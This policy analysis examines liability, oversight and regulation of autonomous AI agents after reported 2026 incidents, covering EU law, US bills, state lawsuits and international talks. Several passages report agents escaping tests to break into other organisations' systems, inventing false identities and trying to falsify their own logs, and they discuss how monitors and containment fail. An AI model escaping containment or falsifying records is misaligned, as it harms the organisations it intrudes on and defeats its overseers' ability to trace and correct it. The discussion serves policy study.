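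If the wholesaler is a company, it cannot use any of this, because only individuals may claim. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data they used professionally or property they used only for work. If the agent erased family photographs that a customer kept on the server, she could claim the cost of recovering them. If it only copied her address and card number, she would need to rely on data protection law, because copying data does not destroy or corrupt it. A developer whose agent escaped from an internal test can argue in its defence that it never put the product on the market or into service.

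Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies like the wholesaler. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. In some cases where a developer had breached a duty of care, it would have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI system's behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The wholesaler must therefore rely on its own country's ordinary negligence law, and these laws vary across the EU.

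### Whether the AI Act requires human oversight of agents

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The company that develops the underlying model has the duties described earlier. The Act treats the agent itself as an AI system, which counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

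The Act requires only high-risk systems to be built so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Critics say that most agents therefore escape its oversight duties. No agent is subject to these duties yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Even after those dates, the duties will mostly not cover agents that write code, book travel or sort email. The coding agent that deleted a company's database, for example, was not being used for a listed purpose.

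The Act can also be read as covering some general agents, because it determines a system's intended purpose from what its provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company advertises an agent for any office task and does not exclude recruitment, a regulator could treat recruitment as an intended purpose and the agent as high-risk. An employer that used a general agent to screen job applicants could also take on the provider's duties. But a provider could weaken the argument about advertising by forbidding the uses the Act lists as high-risk in its terms. The critics therefore seem right about most agents, though not about many of those that banks and personnel departments use.

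A start-up that builds an email agent on another company's model may have neither the Act's duties for model developers nor its duties for high-risk systems. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent's accidental escape during testing probably doesn't fall under that exception, because the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

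Even where the oversight duty applies, people may not be able to keep up with the agent. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies rely on other AI systems to monitor them.

### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance therefore recommends limiting what an agent can access and reserving human attention for the most important decisions. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, decide who is accountable for it, and require a person's approval for actions that are risky or hard to undo. The shopkeeper's agent might browse websites freely but need a person's approval before logging in to anything.

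The framework is voluntary but may gain some legal weight, because a court deciding what reasonable care requires could ask why a company ignored well-known official advice. It is written mainly for organisations that deploy agents, so it offers less guidance to a laboratory testing how well an agent can carry out attacks.

In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre has consulted on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. Companies already give ordinary software its own credentials. Agents are harder to manage because they act on a person's behalf, may start other agents and can change their plans mid-task, so nobody can list in advance every permission they will need.

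Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would give some of these ideas legal force. It would let consumers choose an agent to deal with large online platforms for them. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the agent's authority would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep a registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A record of what the shopkeeper had authorised would help settle who was at fault, but the bill's access rules would not cover the wholesaler, because they apply only to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers.

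### What investigators can compel

Victims rarely have evidence about how an agent was trained and tested, so much depends on what public authorities can obtain from developers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in late September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce those demands. Some of the people Johnson interviewed thought it could also fine developers by treating unauthorised hacking as an unfair or deceptive practice. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

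California has gone further. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A court can order a company to comply with a subpoena, but getting that order takes time. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the department accuses OpenAI of answering mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

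California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two old, general laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. Under public nuisance law, it alleges that the testing was a danger to a considerable number of people. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these reports are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

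California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading safety statement. An injunction could matter more than either penalty, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests, including tests of models it never releases.

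Other plaintiffs have asked courts to stop development. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an order temporarily barring OpenAI from developing its technology further. On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze work on advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A judge is more likely to order better containment than to halt an industry over harm that has not yet happened.

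Bonta has also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in calling on Congress to regulate large AI models. Their letter has no legal force, though each of them can investigate companies under state law. Australia has taken the route of a parliamentary hearing, which has more power over witnesses. An Australian committee can summon people and documents, and Parliament can punish a refusal as contempt, but it would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in California. It can't award compensation or impose a fine for the intrusion itself.

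### Proposals on liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the computer-crime statute, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. This would address the developer's test, because liability would not require anyone to have intended the break-in, and a company measuring an agent's hacking skill can hardly deny knowing about it.

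But "reason to know" is close to ordinary negligence, and Murphy wants company heads to face prison. Criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness unless somebody has been seriously hurt. The bill would also apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. It is unclear what makes an agent reckless, and a shopkeeper might face prosecution over an agent he could not inspect. Enforcing the developer's duty only through civil law would keep most of the bill's benefits and avoid these problems. A House Democrat has separately drafted a bill to help people sue AI developers for damages, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

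Weil would go further and make developers strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. The law already treats blasting and keeping wild animals this way, because they stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Bills in Rhode Island and New York follow a similar principle. Under them, the developer would pay if an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was negligent. The wholesaler would no longer need to show what reasonable care in training a frontier model involves.

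The Hugging Face attack supports strict liability less well than Weil thought in July. He argued that OpenAI's precautions had failed even though they were not obviously careless. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring tools would have raised the alarm in time, which suggests that better care could have prevented the attack. The escape of 20 September is better evidence for his view, because it happened after the company had strengthened its controls. Courts also tend to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, which would include testing an agent's ability to attack but may soon exclude using an agent to compare prices.

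Liability deters a company less when the potential harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected cost to other people is $500 million, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $10 million. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. Weil wants the requirement to begin when a company uses a model internally, or even earlier, because a rule that began at release would have missed the July attack.

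Insurers will not cover every catastrophe, so Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk a company took. If an escape caused $1 million in damage but carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the extra award would be $10 million. Nobody could estimate such a probability with much confidence. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional, although courts may consider the harm that could have occurred. This limit would hinder the proposal most when a company took a large risk that caused little damage.

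Other proposals would make it easier to find out who was responsible. One is an agent identifier, which would mark an agent's traffic with the name of the company or user behind it. Hugging Face could have used it to learn at once whose model was attacking. But criminals would remove the mark, and so might an agent that can invent false identities, as one did in the British test. The identifier would have to come from equipment that the agent can't alter.

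Mandatory logs raise the same problem, because some OpenAI agents experimented with falsifying their own records. Logs kept by a separate system would be more reliable, and would give a plaintiff evidence that only the developer now holds. They would also contain users' private information, so a law would have to limit how long companies keep them and who can read them.

The wholesaler can't sue if it never learns of the break-in, and the organisations that Anthropic notified might not have learned of theirs otherwise. Several senators backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, but public reports often leave out the names of victims. The wholesaler would be helped more by a rule that developers must notify the owner of any system their agent enters, within a few days and even if no one was hurt. Complying would cost little for developers that keep good logs.

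## The case for and against binding rules

Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI begin after something has gone wrong. People who want binding duties on AI developers hope to prevent the next incident, and their argument depends on four claims:

- voluntary commitments weaken when companies compete;
- legislators can define duties that will still make sense when they take effect;
- public bodies can check whether companies comply;
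- national rules help even when some developers and attackers are abroad.

### Whether promises survive competition

The best evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, because the company gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

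Yet in 2026 both companies paused training and testing after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI shelved a model. No law required these steps. The pauses must have been expensive, so they are evidence that reputation and conscience can restrain companies. But they came after the break-ins, when investigators and the public were watching, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

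Firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. But an attacker needs only one supplier and can choose it from the other 20 per cent, so 80 per cent coverage is not the success it would be against pollution, where the harm depends on firms' average behaviour.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary standards mainly because it fears losing ground to China. NDTV reports that Trump insists more regulation would hinder the United States in that competition. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November Trump called AI almost entirely positive, though he accepted that its drawbacks need care, and rejected any "globalist regulation".

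Voluntary standards are also quick. The companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to have outside auditors by the end of the year. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that four years after Congress passed its reporting law for cyberattacks, nobody had settled which incidents had to be reported. But promises protect people only if companies keep them, and the accord has no penalty for breaking them. The administration's approach also hasn't protected companies from sudden intervention, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

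### What OpenAI and the attorneys general want

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress for mandatory rules based on what a model can do and promises to support state laws until Congress acts. The request covers common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

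A testing rule could require only that a company test a model before releasing it, or it could also block the release if the result is bad. In June OpenAI supported the weaker version. It wanted compulsory federal evaluations but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Officials would then learn more about a dangerous model but could not stop its release.

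OpenAI had already asked California in August to add rules to its frontier AI law, which Fortune (2026) described as a break with the assumption that all companies prefer less regulation. A leading company can gain from regulation because it can afford compliance staff and the law also binds rivals that might cut corners. DNA suppliers that already screen want a mandate for much the same reason, and their self-interest doesn't make the mandate a bad idea. But legislators shouldn't assume that the duties OpenAI proposes are the most a developer could manage.

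In late September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal regulation that leaves state AI laws in place and also lets states enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Under their proposal, AI safety specialists would oversee the testing of models against uniform standards, and the government would publish what it learned from incidents so that other companies could fix similar faults (Infobae, *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación*, 2026).

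State enforcement would protect the law from a federal administration that chose to neglect it. But dozens of attorneys general might interpret the same duty differently.

### Whether legislators can define the duties

The Institute for Security and Technology makes the most serious objection to OpenAI's June proposal. It notes that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks. The proposal's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal doesn't define. Under such a law, a company could not tell whether its model was covered, and a judge could not easily tell whether the company had broken the law.

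Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that legislators must first decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

However, some useful duties don't require measuring a model's abilities. A duty to notify the owner of any system that an agent breaks into would have applied to the incidents of 2026 and would still make sense for much more capable models. Congress could write such duties into a statute and let an agency revise the tests and thresholds, as the European Commission can with its computation threshold.

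Others would avoid broad AI law and control a few narrow points that an attack must pass through. ChinaTalk favours DNA screening partly because it is relatively easy to verify. A duty to screen should also go out of date slowly, since it doesn't depend on which model designed a sequence. ChinaTalk cites a British estimate that every £1 spent on screening prevents £3.50 in losses, although any such figure depends on guesses about rare outbreaks.

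This approach suits biology best. Cyber attackers also need services such as hosting and payments, but they can replace a provider that cuts them off more easily than a novice can replace a DNA supplier. When an agent escapes from a test, the chokepoint is the developer's own network connection. Requiring a control there would place a duty on an AI developer, which this approach was meant to avoid.

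### Whether public bodies can check compliance

The DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, already gives NIST more work than its guaranteed funding covers. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, so a new law on model testing would probably add to NIST's workload.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency exists largely to help the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with those operators. Yet the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in the project when Trump announced it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The agency does help run Gold Eagle, the programme for sharing information about software flaws, so the government has not excluded it from AI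 security altogether.

Officials also depend on developers for much of their evidence. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the federal testing center would develop the missing evaluation methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since the companies own the models and know them best. But a company that helps design a test can steer it towards dangers its model handles well, and an agency with few experts may not notice.

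Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can run demanding tests of its own. But agents in its July test acted against real people and organisations, so a government that tests powerful models must also be able to contain them.

Private auditors could do some of the work. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the panel Keith describes that his colleagues worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. An agency could instead assign the auditor and bill the developer, which would require few public employees.

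Regulators' limited capacity is a good reason to prefer rules that are easy to check. A small office can confirm that a hospital received notice of a break-in, but it would need scientists, computing power and access to the model to judge whether a company's biological tests were hard enough.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. If Congress replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a weak federal law, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

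The administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these efforts:

- In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department's new task force has since taken over that work, according to National Law Review.
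- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the commission can erase state law in this way. It is right about executive orders, which can tell officials to sue but can't repeal a statute. Federal pressure may still affect state bills. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

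Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed three years instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the same computation threshold as California's law. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws.

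In November Trahan proposed "floor pre-emption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Judges might struggle to decide which law is more protective. For example, a federal law might require a report of every unauthorised intrusion within 72 hours, while a state law might require one within 24 hours but only if somebody was hurt. A court could reasonably call either law more protective, since the federal one covers more intrusions but allows more time to report them.

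The technology industry wants a single national standard. Schruers warns that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, and CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. The three frontier laws create much less of a patchwork because they closely resemble one another and put their heaviest duties on a few large developers.

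In November the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped agents would mostly fall to Washington. That division makes sense if Congress acts, but states would take a risk by giving up their frontier laws before it does.

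In early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state frontier laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include the floor, wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

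### Open weights and foreign developers

National rules are most useful against agents that escape from a company's own tests. American companies ran most of the tests that led to the break-ins of 2026, so an American law could have bound those companies whatever China did. National rules are less useful against criminals, who can switch to a foreign open-weight model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

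The argument about China is stronger against some duties than others. A law that delayed every American model by six months could end the United States' lead. But a duty to monitor tests and notify victims would hardly slow a large laboratory, and might protect its lead by making its models harder to steal.

Defenders of open-weight models object that a duty to monitor every user would amount to a ban on open release, because no open developer could fulfil it. They argue that open models help researchers and small companies, and let a hospital use AI without sending patient records elsewhere. They also want regulators to consider only the danger that an open model adds to what people can already obtain. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency largely accepted this reasoning and advised the government to watch for new risks but not to restrict open weights for now.

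That advice predates models that can build exploits by themselves, and nobody could recall such a model once it was public. A reasonable compromise would be to require tests before publication, because open developers can meet that requirement as well as closed ones. It is hard to decide what result should block publication, especially without agreed tests.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

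The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

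The incident channel could be the most useful part. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation and help the hospital. But US officials can only warn Beijing about escapes they know about, so the channel would work better if American law required developers to report them.

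Officials had yet to settle the channel's details when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This promise about armed forces is worthwhile, but it doesn't cover criminals, laboratories or DNA suppliers. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the meeting produced no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

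ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In "contingent" cooperation, such as arms control, each side limits itself only if the other does, so each must be able to detect cheating. In "demonstrated" cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows evidence of it. DNA screening is a good candidate for the second kind because China would benefit from preventing an outbreak even if the United States did nothing.

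### Proposals to slow the frontier

Under an agreement to slow AI development, each company or country would slow down on the condition that the others did too, because any that slowed alone could fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The attorneys general also want countries to cooperate on pacing AI, and want people "unburdened by profit maximization" to make the safety decisions, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026).

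Embedded evaluators could make a pacing agreement easier to trust. If two laboratories promised not to start a large training run before a certain date, evaluators inside each could confirm that neither had started. They could also see problems as they arose, whereas METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. However, a company that invites evaluators can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. A law could guarantee their access and let them report to officials without the company's consent.

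Competing AI companies that agree to delay their products may violate antitrust law. Government approval could solve this, but an administration that opposes burdensome regulation may not want to give it. An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding treaty unlikely while he is president.

### How several partial controls might combine

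No single control has to be perfect if an attacker must get past several. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND strategy that applies this idea to biology through nine mutually reinforcing measures. RAND's researchers assessed what different kinds of attackers can do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, and how each measure would make those steps harder.

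Suppose an attacker has to get past a chatbot's filters, a DNA supplier's screening and a rented laboratory's customer checks, and each stops 70 per cent of attempts. If the three controls fail independently, the share of attempts that get past all of them is

**0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent**

The controls are rarely independent. Someone skilled enough to get around one is more likely to get around the others, and a state laboratory that makes its own DNA avoids two of them. Under RAND's strategy, limits on information and materials may stop a person with few resources, while a state may have to be persuaded that an attack would achieve too little to justify its risks and expense.

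The strategy also relies on detection. A person might question three chatbots, order DNA from four suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only ambiguous signals, but together these could form a clear pattern. The RAND researchers conclude that detecting that pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no company can provide alone. Such a system would also collect data on many innocent scientists, so a law creating it would need strict limits on who could search it.

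Layers of defence work less well against cyberattacks because attackers can easily try again after failing. A biological attacker with time and money for three attempts would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting past all three controls at least once. An intruder whose software made 100 attempts against equally good defences would have about a 94 per cent chance. The real figure should be lower if defenders learn from failed attempts, so sharing warnings quickly is even more valuable against cyberattacks than in biology.

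One company may control every layer of protection around an autonomous agent. In July, OpenAI was relying on isolation without its cyber safeguards or monitoring tools, so few protections remained once the agents got out. The threat of a fine can influence managers but may have no effect on an agent, and an AI model used to monitor the agent may share its weaknesses. A cloud provider or outside evaluator with the power to cut an agent's connection would be a more independent safeguard than another tool run by the same team.
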